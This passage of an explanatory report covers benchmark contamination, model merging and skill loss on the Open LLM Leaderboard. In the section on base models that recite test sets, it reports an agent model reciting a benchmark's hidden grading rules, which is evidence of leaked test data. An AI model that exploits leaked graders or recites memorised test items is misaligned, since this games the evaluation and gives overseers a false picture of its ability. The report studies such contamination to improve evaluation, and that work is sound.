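A model gained almost exactly 2 points on ARC after training on a different test. That weakens fblgit's argument, although the leaked test here was Winogrande, not GSM8K. The reason for the ARC gain is unclear. Two points is only 23 questions, so luck may have contributed, and practice at choosing between two answers could help on any multiple-choice test. A rise on several tests is therefore poor evidence that a model wasn't trained on test questions.

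HDiffusion, in *[ flag ] udkai/Garrulus*, asked for a flag so that nobody would merge the model by mistake, but merges of Hromada's models soon filled the top of the leaderboard. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported that every 7B model ranked above NeuralBeagle14 appeared to be contaminated. Several were merges of merges, though their makers had named the parent models. SaylorTwift flagged them all.

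### The limits of flagging by hand

Maintainers flagged a model by adding a line to the leaderboard's code that paired the model's name with a link to the discussion about it. Habib did this for one suspected model in *flag model*. Users had to do most of the investigating. One complained that they couldn't report a long list of models because Hugging Face limited new users to one post a day.

Clémentine Fourrier explained in the Marcoroni discussion that the maintainers had to check each reported model individually, which took time away from improving the leaderboard. They could require a licence and a description for every submission, but had no good way to make developers declare their training data or a model's parents. They also did not usually flag models that had already disappeared from the Hub. Marcoroni was never flagged because its developers had deleted it, but its descendants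 stayed in the rankings.

SaylorTwift said that automatic testing would have required Hugging Face to run thousands of models again, because the detection tool needed detailed outputs that the evaluations had not saved. One user proposed testing a few popular ancestors instead of every descendant. This would have needed much less computing, but it depended on the missing information about parent models.

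### Whether further training removes contamination

Long training on new text can make a model forget leaked questions. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training text, repeating some 4 times and others up to 144 times. They held back another 10,000 questions and measured the effect of the leak as the difference in accuracy between the inserted and held-back questions.

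That difference grew with the size of the model. After training on 7 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with 4 copies of each question, it was 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. The difference shrank as the models trained on more text. In the smaller model, 12 copies produced a difference of 18 points after about 5 billion tokens and no measurable difference after about 37 billion. When Bordt and colleagues included the questions only in an early stage of training, about 12 billion tokens of fresh text removed even the effect of 144 copies. However, forgetting stalled when they trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens.

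They then gave a larger model, AI2's OLMo-7B, four copies of four benchmarks partway through its training. Its scores rose by 17 points on average. Another 25,000 training steps removed 87% of the gain, leaving about 2 points on two of the benchmarks.

Leaked test questions have a longer-lasting effect when they are repeated many times throughout training. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, spread test questions evenly through the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. At the end of training, the model had an advantage of about 1 point on questions that had appeared 4 times and 19 points on those that had appeared 144 times.

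Hobbyists' fine-tunes are far shorter than any of these runs. One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If the settings stay constant, the share of an old change to the weights that remains after T steps is

remaining share = (1 − learning rate × weight decay)^T

With Garrulus's learning rate of 0.00005 and a common weight decay of 0.1, the parent's weights would keep 99.9% of their size after 200 steps. Garrulus actually trained only a small set of added weights and left its parent's weights unchanged. Bordt and colleagues found that models forget faster than this formula implies, so the calculation does not prove that a fine-tuned model remembers everything. But 200 steps is very few next to 25,000, and fine-tuners often go through one small dataset several times, much as in the experiment where forgetting stalled. Merging may cause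 more forgetting, since averaging with a clean model dilutes whatever stored the answers, but none of these experiments included merging.

Fine-tuning on clean data can even restore a contaminated model's advantage after it has faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave four small base models another 25 billion tokens of pretraining. For one copy of each model, the data near the start included five repetitions of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP, a programming test. By the end, the contaminated copies scored about the same as the clean ones. They then fine-tuned both copies on the benchmarks' official training sets, which contained no test questions. After that, the contaminated copies led by more than 2 points in all but one case, and the largest lead was 4 points.

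After ordinary fine-tuning, the contaminated copies led only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, they also did a little better on similar tests that had not leaked, so part of their gain was real skill. The leads are small enough to need caution. For two models that get about half of GSM8K right, the study's method gives a margin of error of almost 4 points, not counting differences between training runs. The finding rests on the leads being consistent across models and tests. If it holds for larger models, a developer who trains on the test task may revive a leak without knowing it existed.

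### Base models that recite test sets

For most of the leaderboard's existence, people suspected fine-tunes and merges of having been trained on test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, found whole test sets in the base models themselves.

Evaluators normally show a base model a few solved examples and then a question. If nothing stops it, the model answers and then writes more questions in the same style. The study's researchers switched off the stopping rules and compared this extra text with the rest of the benchmark. They counted a test example as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any options or accompanying text, and the official answer. They ignored differences in spacing and capital letters but did not accept paraphrases or count examples from the prompt. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a programming test, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base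 wrote out the next four in order, with the official solutions and the original misspelling "examble".

The researchers tried four public base models on 20 benchmarks. These are the nine on which at least one model leaked 5% or more of the examples:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
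| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| MBPP | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| MBPP+ | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 7.4% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |

On the other 11, no model leaked more than 3.9%. The WinoGrande figures probably do not reflect leaks, because WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, and a model that sees one can work out the other. A result of 0% does not prove that a model is uncontaminated, because the model may have learned an answer without reciting the question word for word.

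To see how far the models' scores depended on leaked examples, the researchers calculated what they call an Anti-Hack score. They ran the benchmarks in the normal way, marked every leaked example wrong and divided by the full number of examples:

Anti-Hack score = 100 × (correct answers to examples that did not leak) / (all examples)

| Base model | Ordinary average | Anti-Hack average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
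| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the scoring rule is harsh because it also takes away credit for leaked questions that a model could have solved unaided. ERNIE's GSM8K score drops from 91.21 to 17.21, but with 80.1% of the questions leaked, a perfect model could have reached only 19.9. ERNIE got about 86% of the remaining questions right, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. Memory seems to have mattered more on GPQA's science questions, where ERNIE got 50% of the remaining questions right and 76% of the leaked ones. ERNIE's accuracy on the remaining questions averages about 84% over all 20 benchmarks, which would keep it in first place.

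That figure is probably too generous, because if four-fifths of a test set got into the training data, the rest very likely did too. The recitations are strong evidence that ERNIE's training data included test questions, but measuring how good the model is would require new questions.

The study also found signs of leaked tests in models trained to work as agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks. One task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 is to write a harmony in the style of Bach, but the instructions don't specify each voice's range. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. An automatic judge found such hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

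Someone who fine-tunes ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base on clean data starts with most of HumanEval and GSM8K already in the weights. The usual precautions, such as searching the fine-tuning data or requiring developers to disclose it, would not reveal these test questions. Developers who chose among these four base models by average score would have picked ERNIE.

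## Choosing and tuning merges by benchmark score

A developer who merges models can use benchmark scores to pick the parent models and then to decide how to combine them. Merging needs no training, so most of the work in trying another version is testing it.

### The arithmetic of merging

If θ₁ and θ₂ stand for all the weights of two models, their weighted average is

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ is the first parent's share, between 0 and 1.

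SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, treats each set of weights as an arrow and moves from one arrow to the other along an arc instead of a straight line:

θ = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

Here Ω is the angle between the arrows, and t runs from 0 at the first parent to 1 at the second. Following the arc keeps the merged weights from shrinking, whereas the plain average of two equally long arrows at right angles is 29% shorter than either. At an angle of 10 degrees, the average is only 0.4% shorter. Fine-tunes of one base model usually point in nearly the same direction because fine-tuning changes most weights only a little, so SLERP and plain averaging should give almost the same result for them.

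Task arithmetic combines the changes that fine-tuning made, not the weights themselves. Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tune's gives a "task vector", τ, and the merge adds several of these to the base model:

θ = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

If the shares add up to 1, the merge is a weighted average. They can also add up to more than 1, so that each parent contributes its changes at full strength.

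Parents' changes can cancel out when averaged. Suppose fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.04 in one model and by 0.02 in another, but lowered it by 0.03 in a third. The average change is only 0.01. TIES tries to prevent this in three steps. It first trims each task vector, keeping the largest changes and resetting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the larger total, which here is up (0.06 against 0.03). Finally, it averages only the changes in that direction, which gives 0.03. DARE instead deletes a random share p of the changes in each task vector and divides the rest by 1 − p, so if it deletes 90% of them, the remaining changes become ten times larger. Developers often apply DARE first and then TIES, a combination known as DARE-TIES.

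Developers can also stack layers from different models, which hobbyists call frankenmerging. They therefore have many choices to make, including which parent models to use, what share each contributes (which can vary by layer), how much to trim and how to order the layers. They can make any of these choices by trying several options and keeping the one with the best benchmark score.

### Parents from the top of the table

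*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) reported that merges dominated the Open LLM Leaderboard by March 2024. It said many people considered merging a "black art" because makers relied on intuition to choose models and settings. Most makers also aimed at the leaderboard's few tests. Much of the Marcoroni family seems to have grown this way, with makers picking high scorers by hand and merging them. Merges remained common to the leaderboard's end, and *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) put their share at around 30%.

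Maxime Labonne, the developer of NeuralBeagle14, automated the process with a program called AutoMerger. It picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them, using SLERP 40% of the time and DARE-TIES 60% of the time, with the same settings for every merge of a given type. The program used scores only to limit which models it could merge.

*A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging* examines 110 of the resulting models. The most common first parent, used in 14 of them, was itself a merge. Merges that did better on TruthfulQA tended to do worse on the other three test collections. Choosing parents from the top 20 may explain some of this. A model that is weak on TruthfulQA needs high scores elsewhere to reach the top 20, so high scores on one test can go with low scores on others among the top models, even if the scores are unrelated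 in general. The data does not include the parents' scores, so it cannot show whether merging improved anything.

### Searching for the best recipe

Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used an evolutionary search to choose the merge settings. The search merges models using a batch of different settings, tests the results, creates new settings similar to the best ones, and repeats. The team wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, so they started with one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from Mistral 7B.

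They used separate questions to guide the search and to test the result. The final test was the Japanese version of MGSM, a translation of the first 250 test questions in GSM8K. To guide the search, they translated the other 1,069 test questions themselves. They had first tried GSM8K's training questions, but the mathematics models had already trained on those, so the scores were misleading.

The main search adjusted just six numbers, two for each parent, over 1,000 trials. An answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. A second search chose which layers to stack, and a third model combined both approaches. The last column of the table is an average over nine Japanese-language tasks:

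| Model | Japanese mathematics | Japanese tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese parent) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (mathematics parent) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (mathematics parent) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| DARE-TIES, standard settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| DARE-TIES, settings from the search | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Stacked layers from the search | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both searches combined | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The search raised the DARE-TIES merge's mathematics score by almost 17 points without changing the parent models. With 250 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. The test questions were not used to choose the settings, so the gain is good evidence of a real improvement on this kind of problem.

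The effects on other abilities were mixed. The DARE-TIES merge beat its Japanese parent by an average of 4.4 points on the nine Japanese tasks, but about half of that gain came from one task, a version of the same mathematics test. On the other eight, the merge was still about 2.5 points better on average, although its score for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 72.1 to 65.7. The stacked model did much worse on the Japanese tasks, scoring below both of its parents, Abel and Shisa Gamma. It beat both at Japanese mathematics, so a developer who looked only at that score would have taken it for an improvement.

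Mencattini and colleagues made the search much cheaper. They estimated that the 1,000-trial search would keep a high-end gaming graphics card busy for more than a month, mostly with answering test questions. Their method, MERGE³, scores each candidate on as few as 20 questions and estimates its result on the rest. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·γ + β))

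Here γ describes the model's abilities, α describes the abilities a question calls for, and β is the question's difficulty. Mencattini and colleagues assumed that a merge's abilities are a weighted mixture of its parents' abilities, so they needed the 20 answers only to estimate the weights of that mixture.

In most of their mathematics experiments, they guided the search with 20 translated GSM8K test questions and tested the result on the rest. The merges beat both parents by 10 to 20% on the translated tests. They also merged models for several languages, using 20 questions per language from ARC, the school science test. The merged model scored 69% in Dutch, compared with 50% for the Dutch parent, and 79% in English, up from 75%.

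Separate test questions were essential because a plain score on 20 questions has a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of many candidates would look far better on those questions than it really was. The separation was imperfect, though, because Mencattini and colleagues estimated the parents' abilities from the parents' answers to the full dataset, including the later test questions. They also checked for false gains by merging an Italian model with itself, and found no improvement. This check is fairly weak, because averaging a model with itself returns the same model.

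Mencattini and colleagues noted that evolved merges were absent from public leaderboards, probably because of the computation required. Evolutionary search is therefore unlikely to explain the high scores of merges on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but it has since become easier to use. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a free software library for evolutionary merging and an alternative, Bayesian optimization, that needs fewer trials. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), which includes the work on MERGE³, reports that the method reduces the computation needed for evaluation by up to 50-fold. A developer can now tune a merge to almost any test that a program can score, and these methods don't require the developer to check the result on questions held back from tuning.

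### Why Hugging Face hid merges

In a version of *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let’s make it steep again*, the post that announced the 2024 relaunch, the leaderboard's maintainers wrote that some models' benchmark results had become unrelated to how well they worked in practice (Fourrier, Habib and colleagues, 2024). They suggested that this could happen when developers merged models chosen for their high scores on the same benchmarks, which seemed to improve performance "selectively on said benchmarks". They added that the idea probably needed more research.

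By then Hugging Face had already removed merges from the leaderboard's default view, so users had to change a filter to see them. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 objected that hiding merges along with deleted models and those flagged for contamination made merging look disreputable. The leaderboard still showed mixture-of-experts models, which contain several specialized sub-networks, and gate369 thought it should treat merges the same way. gate369 had a personal stake, having reached first place several times with merges that most visitors never saw.

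Clémentine Fourrier replied that the main problem was lineage. Someone who fine-tunes a Llama model knows the base model and the fine-tuning data. But the leaderboard contained merges of merges of models that no longer existed, so nobody could work out what data had gone into them. This made accidental contamination easy. Fourrier also said that after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, benchmark results often did not carry over to actual use.

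These are reasonable grounds for caution about long, undocumented lineages, but not about merging itself. A merge of two well-documented models is easier to trace than the tenth fine-tune in a chain whose earlier models have been deleted, yet the filter hid only the merge. The maintainers had rejected a separate leaderboard for merges because some merges were of high quality.

The filter also relied on developers to tag their own merges. Untagged merges stayed in view, which put developers who labelled theirs correctly at a disadvantage. In the discussion *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit, who had made una-cybertron, complained about untagged merges and argued that running a script on two downloaded models is very different from a long training run. The maintainers agreed and offered to flag any examples that users reported.

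A hobbyist who had tested many models supported the maintainers in gate369's discussion. The user found that Einstein v4, a Mistral 7B fine-tune with an average of 66.7, performed about as well as merges that scored around 76. Mixtral 8x7B, a much larger model, scored below 76 but was clearly better than any of them. The user theorized that every model contains a little contamination and that merging adds it together. gate369 eventually accepted that contamination was a problem and blamed it on merging models that were already merges, or "Too many ingredients in the soup".

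### What survives a merge

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) found in *Fuse to Forget* that averaging models tends to preserve what the parent models have in common and weaken what only one of them has learned. Merging two models that have each memorized different test questions is therefore likely to weaken their memory of both sets rather than combine them.

In their first experiments, Zaman and colleagues trained copies of BERT, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. They planted shortcuts in part of the training data, such as a made-up word that always marked a positive review. They trained six models, each with a different shortcut, and averaged their weights. The merged model judged ordinary reviews slightly better than its parents, but its accuracy on reviews that could be solved by the shortcuts fell to about chance. When two parents had learned the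 same shortcut, the merged model kept it almost intact.

They then tested memorized text, which is closer to the problem of leaked test questions. They trained three copies of GPT-2, another small language model, on 3,000 news articles each, of which 1,000 were shared by all three copies and 2,000 were unique to each. They measured memorization with a ratio that is 1.00 for the original GPT-2 and falls as a model memorizes more. Each copy scored 0.22 on its own articles. After averaging, the merged model scored 0.24 on the shared articles, so it had kept almost all of the memorization. It scored about 0.66 on articles that only one copy had been trained on, so it had lost more than half of the memorization there.

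This may be because merging averages the parents' weights. If fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.2 in one parent and left it unchanged in the other, the merged weight rises by only 0.1, whereas it rises by the full 0.2 if fine-tuning raised it by that much in both. Zaman and colleagues also found that shared knowledge usually depends on similar weights in each model, while unshared knowledge depends on different ones.

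This means that merging a contaminated model with a clean one should weaken the leak, while merging two models that saw the same test questions should preserve it. Parents from the top of a leaderboard are more likely to share a leak because a leak helps a model rank highly, and many of the top 7B models also came from the same few ancestors and datasets. The hobbyist's theory therefore needs correcting, because plain averaging would mostly weaken leaks that differ between parents, but a leak they share could persist through many merges.

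The same reasoning applies to abilities that the leaderboard did not test. If two fine-tunes have both kept their base model's French, the merge should keep it too. If one parent has lost most of its French, or only one has learned to write legal documents, the merge may be worse at those things than the better parent. Both parents are probably good at the six leaderboard tests, because the developer chose them for that. This would produce the selective improvement that Fourrier and colleagues suspected, even without contamination.

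This is still only a plausible mechanism. Zaman and colleagues used small, old models and plain weighted averages, and none of their experiments chose parents by benchmark score. Task arithmetic can add each parent's changes at full strength, so it doesn't have to dilute them. Skills from different parents also survived together in Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics model. The search that produced it arrived at shares that added up to nearly 2, which strengthened the parents' changes instead of averaging them. But that search scored candidates on Japanese and mathematics together, so it didn't select for abilities missing from that score.

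### Merges without selected parents

Merges of models that nobody picked for their scores help show how much of a high score comes from selection. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested such merges on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. For each model, they collected 12 public fine-tunes with purposes as different as Italian chat and finance. They drew random groups of 2 to 10, merged each group with six methods, and also merged all 12. They tested the results on 16 benchmarks, including most of those from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

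A single fine-tune scored 1.1 points below its starting model on average. The table gives the average change for merges, also in points relative to the starting model. Hitit and colleagues tried Subspace Boosting, which strengthens the weaker parts of a combined change, on top of two other methods:

| Method | 2 fine-tunes merged | 12 fine-tunes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
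| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

Merging helps a little. With task arithmetic, a merge of two fine-tunes was about one point better than the average fine-tune, and a merge of 12 was about two points better, although nobody had selected the parents. But no method of merging two randomly chosen models noticeably improved on the starting model. Merging alone is therefore unlikely to have caused gaps of nine or ten points like the one the hobbyist described. If that gap was real, better parents, contamination or selection must account for most of it.

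Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best single fine-tune for three of the four starting models. That result is hard to rely on because, in their table, between 17% and 75% of the single fine-tunes outscore the one labelled the best.

In the same study, merging all 12 fine-tunes of Llama 3.2 3B with Iso-C improved the score on PROST, a test of physical reasoning, by 13% but lowered the average over all 16 benchmarks by 2.5 points. Someone who chose a merging method by its PROST score could have picked one of the worst methods overall.

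Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, found even less benefit on leaderboard tests. They merged official 7B models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, using five methods to combine the chat model with either the mathematics or the programming model. On five of the six tests from version 2 of the leaderboard, the merges mostly scored between their parents. On the hardest MATH problems, they scored below even the weaker parent. SLERP did best, while TIES and DARE-TIES were often worse than both parents.

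Sigrist and Waldis found a different pattern when they trained simple classifiers to read grammatical information from each model's last layer, in more than 160 small tasks. Nearly all the merges of the chat and mathematics models contained more information about word and sentence structure than either parent did. This suggests that what a leaderboard leaves out does not always get worse, although a classifier can find information that the model never uses when it writes. The leaderboard scores correlated only weakly with the classifier results, at 0.14 to 0.33 even for grammar, where the correlation was strongest.

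Neither study tests the maintainers' hypothesis directly. To do so, one could choose parents by their scores on half of a set of benchmarks, merge them, and compare the gains on that half with the gains on the other half. Merges of randomly chosen parents would serve as a control. Without such a test, the hypothesis rests on the maintainers' experience and on indirect evidence, such as the way averaging preserves shared leaks.

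### The case for merges

Merging works best when the parents have clearly different strengths and the maker tests the combination on new questions. A merge by Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI solved some Japanese mathematics problems that none of its three parents could solve. They also fine-tuned each parent on the same 1,069 questions that had guided the search for the merge. The best of these fine-tunes scored only 43.2 on the mathematics test, and most of them got worse at the general Japanese tasks. In that comparison, merging worked better than training on the same data and did less harm to other skills. Hitit and colleagues found something similar when they chose parents by subject instead of at random. A merge of mathematics and medical models did almost as well in each field as merges of specialists in that field alone.

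Users sometimes preferred merges too. The hobbyist who called merges' scores inaccurate still used a merge, Trinity v1, more than any other model. Trinity v1 was also one of the merges contaminated with TruthfulQA prompts from the Nectar dataset.

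## What happens to skills the leaderboard does not test

When a derivative beats its parent on a leaderboard, its untested skills may have improved, stayed the same or declined. Only a decline is capability loss, so a model whose arithmetic improved while its French stayed the same has not lost a capability.

A single training run can have all three effects. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, trained Llama 2 7B on MMLU's official training set and then gave it other tests as well:

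| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.95 | 51.61 | +8.66 |
| C3 (Chinese dialogues) | 37.72 | 78.10 | +40.38 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 71.68 | 81.96 | +10.28 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 70.78 | 69.64 | −1.14 |
| HellaSwag | 55.34 | 49.46 | −5.88 |
| GSM8K | 12.96 | 2.43 | −10.53 |

The large gain on C3 probably came from practice with multiple-choice questions, since the training set included reading exercises from other benchmarks. GSM8K requires a worked solution, which multiple-choice practice doesn't teach. A leaderboard with only MMLU would have shown neither result.

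### Why training can erase a skill

A language model stores all its skills in the same weights. At each training step, the training program changes the weights to reduce the model's errors on the current batch of examples. If the batch contains arithmetic but no French, the program adjusts weights used for both skills to improve the model's arithmetic, without accounting for the effect on its French.

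*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper limit on the forgetting in one step, which is proportional to

learning rate × √(loss on the current batch)

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the new data, so large steps on unfamiliar data are the most dangerous to existing skills. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) used different learning rates to train a small Qwen3 model to judge a writer's stance in Chinese text. At the lowest rate, the model gained 12.0 points on that task and kept 97% of its right answers on four unrelated tests. At 30 times that rate, it still gained 9.7 points but kept only 82%. Its average on the unrelated tests fell by 3 points, but its largest drop was almost 20.

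Limited capacity may also contribute to forgetting. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a small model trained on a very large dataset may be unable to store new information without overwriting some of the old. Mixing some of the original training data into the new data greatly reduces forgetting. Hobbyists who fine-tuned Mistral 7B could not do this directly, because Mistral AI never released the model's training data.

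Selecting the variants with the highest leaderboard scores removes those whose damage lowers their scores. If the leaderboard doesn't test French, a variant that has lost only its French scores the same as one that kept it, so selection doesn't favor either. Selection affects French only if changes in French correlate with changes in the tested skills.

### A formula from breeding

Breeders who choose cows for their milk also change traits that they did not select for. Quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary by degree, calls this a correlated response. Applied to models, the formula is

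expected untested change = mean untested change + correlation × selection intensity × spread of untested changes

The correlation is between the changes in the tested and untested skills, and the spread is a standard deviation. Selection intensity is how far the selected models' average tested change is from the average for all models, in standard deviations of that change. It is 2.06 if a developer keeps the top 5%.

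Suppose that fine-tuning changes the tested score by −1 point on average and the untested skill by −3, each with a spread of 3 points. The −1 is close to what Hitit and colleagues measured for public fine-tunes, but the other numbers are invented for illustration. The selected models' tested scores rise by −1 + 2.06 × 3 = 5.2 points, whatever the correlation. Their untested skill depends on it heavily:

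| Correlation | Tested change | Untested change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +5.2 | +0.7 |
| 0.3 | +5.2 | −1.1 |
| 0 | +5.2 | −3.0 |
| −0.3 | +5.2 | −4.9 |

With a correlation of 0.3, selection reduces the average loss in the untested skill but does not eliminate it. If the changes follow bell curves, about 65% of the selected models have got worse at that skill, compared with 84% of all the variants. The selected models improve at it on average only if the correlation is above 0.49. Three generations in a row with the same average changes as in the 0.3 case would raise the tested score by 15.5 points and lower the untested one by 3.4.

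Luck and benchmark-specific gain weaken the correlation between the score and the untested skill, because they raise the score but are unrelated to that skill. In the earlier example where variants differed equally in general skill and benchmark-specific gain, skill accounted for about 45% of the variance in scores. If the tested and untested skills had a correlation of 0.6, the correlation between the score and the untested skill would be only 0.6 × √0.45 = 0.40. In the table, that would turn the gain of 0.7 points into a loss of 0.5.

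### Training on benchmark data

Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles preparing a model for a leaderboard. They trained three models on the official training sets of all 16 of their benchmarks, which included five of the six tests from version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Llama 2 7B gained an average of 9.2 points on those five.

They then tried three tasks that were not in the training data. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, XSum for a summary of a news article, and HumanEval for short programs. To see whether ordinary fine-tuning would repair any damage, they also gave both the original and the benchmark-trained model some instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

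| Version of the model | LAMBADA | XSum | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.20 | 8.67 | 26.83 |
| Benchmark training | 61.00 | 0.25 | 8.54 |
| Instruction tuning only | 60.30 | 8.64 | 28.66 |
| Benchmark training, then instruction tuning | 53.60 | 8.55 | 20.73 |

The model seemed to lose its ability to summarize, but a little instruction tuning restored nearly all of it. Benchmark training had probably changed how the model responded to requests for summaries rather than removing the ability. Its programming ability recovered only partly, and its LAMBADA score stayed about 7 points behind. A developer who built on the benchmark-trained model would therefore have started at a disadvantage that the model's leaderboard scores did not show.

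OpenLLaMA, with 3 billion parameters, also got worse at all three tasks. The smallest model, GPT-Neo, hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues call their set-up extreme because they trained only on benchmark data, whereas most fine-tuners would mix in other data. They also didn't choose among many variants. The experiment shows that tested scores can rise while other skills get much worse, but not how often that happened on the leaderboard.

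### Counting newly failed questions

A model's score can hide losses, because questions that it newly gets right cancel out those that it newly gets wrong:

net change = newly passed − newly failed

In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), fine-tuning lowered a Qwen2 7B model's score on the MATH problems from 46.2% to 39.7%. The net loss was 6.5 points, but the model newly failed 9.1% of the problems, so it must have newly solved about 2.6%. Losses and gains can also cancel almost exactly. When Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on 256 medical exam questions, the model newly failed 3.56% of the questions on four other tests and newly passed 3.61%, so its average score changed by only 0.05 points.

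In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) also counted the questions that a parent model solved but its fine-tuned version failed, using 13 public models fine-tuned to reason. Most of these models had improved overall, but the questions they had lost made up between 6.1% and 16.0% of all questions, on average over three tests. OpenR1-Qwen-7B scored 56.6% on a set of olympiad problems, up from its parent's 42.5%, but the problems that only its parent solved made up 9.2% of the set.

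Some newly failed questions are ones the original model had answered correctly only by guessing. If two models guess independently on a test with four options, the first will be right and the second wrong on 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75% of the questions, on average. GPQA, one of Li and colleagues' three tests, has four options, and the fine-tunes newly failed 8% to 22% of its questions. Guessing could account for much of that. The mathematics results are better evidence of lost skills, because a written answer is hard to guess.

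Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, corrected for guessing. For a test with k options, they subtracted

chance failures = [(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after)

The part in square brackets estimates how many of the parent's right answers were lucky guesses. They compared almost 30 derivatives with their parents on 12 benchmarks. After the correction, six of them had these results, in percent of questions:

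| Derivative | Newly failed | Newly passed |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Most of the general-purpose models gained at least as much as they lost, and Harmon and colleagues concluded that further training does not automatically erode a model's knowledge. But a balanced total can hide gains in one skill and losses in another. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct newly passed 19.3% of mathematics questions and newly failed 7.3%, but it newly passed 3.9% of questions about sports and films and newly failed 25.3%.

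Part of the apparent damage to the two mathematics models at the bottom of the table is probably due to answer format. OpenMath2 newly failed 17.1% of the multiple-choice mathematics questions, but a model trained on mathematics is unlikely to have forgotten that much of it. Harmon and colleagues noticed that some narrowly trained models answered with a number when they were told to give the letter of an option. Qwen2.5-Math sometimes produced random text in several languages. Ordinary variation between runs seems to matter less, since INTELLECT-2, which barely differs from its parent, newly failed only 1.3% of the questions.

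Larger models can lose skills too. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on legal data. Compared with the original model, its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, which were both in version 2 of the leaderboard, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%.

Across seven models, Thede and colleagues found that instruction tuning did the most harm. Under matched training conditions, it caused an average decline of 12.7%, compared with 2.7% for DPO. Many leaderboard favourites, including NeuralBeagle14, finished their training with DPO, so they may have lost less than the instruction-tuning results suggest. The averages also include changes in behaviour, such as shorter answers, that some users would welcome.

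### Choosing training settings by score

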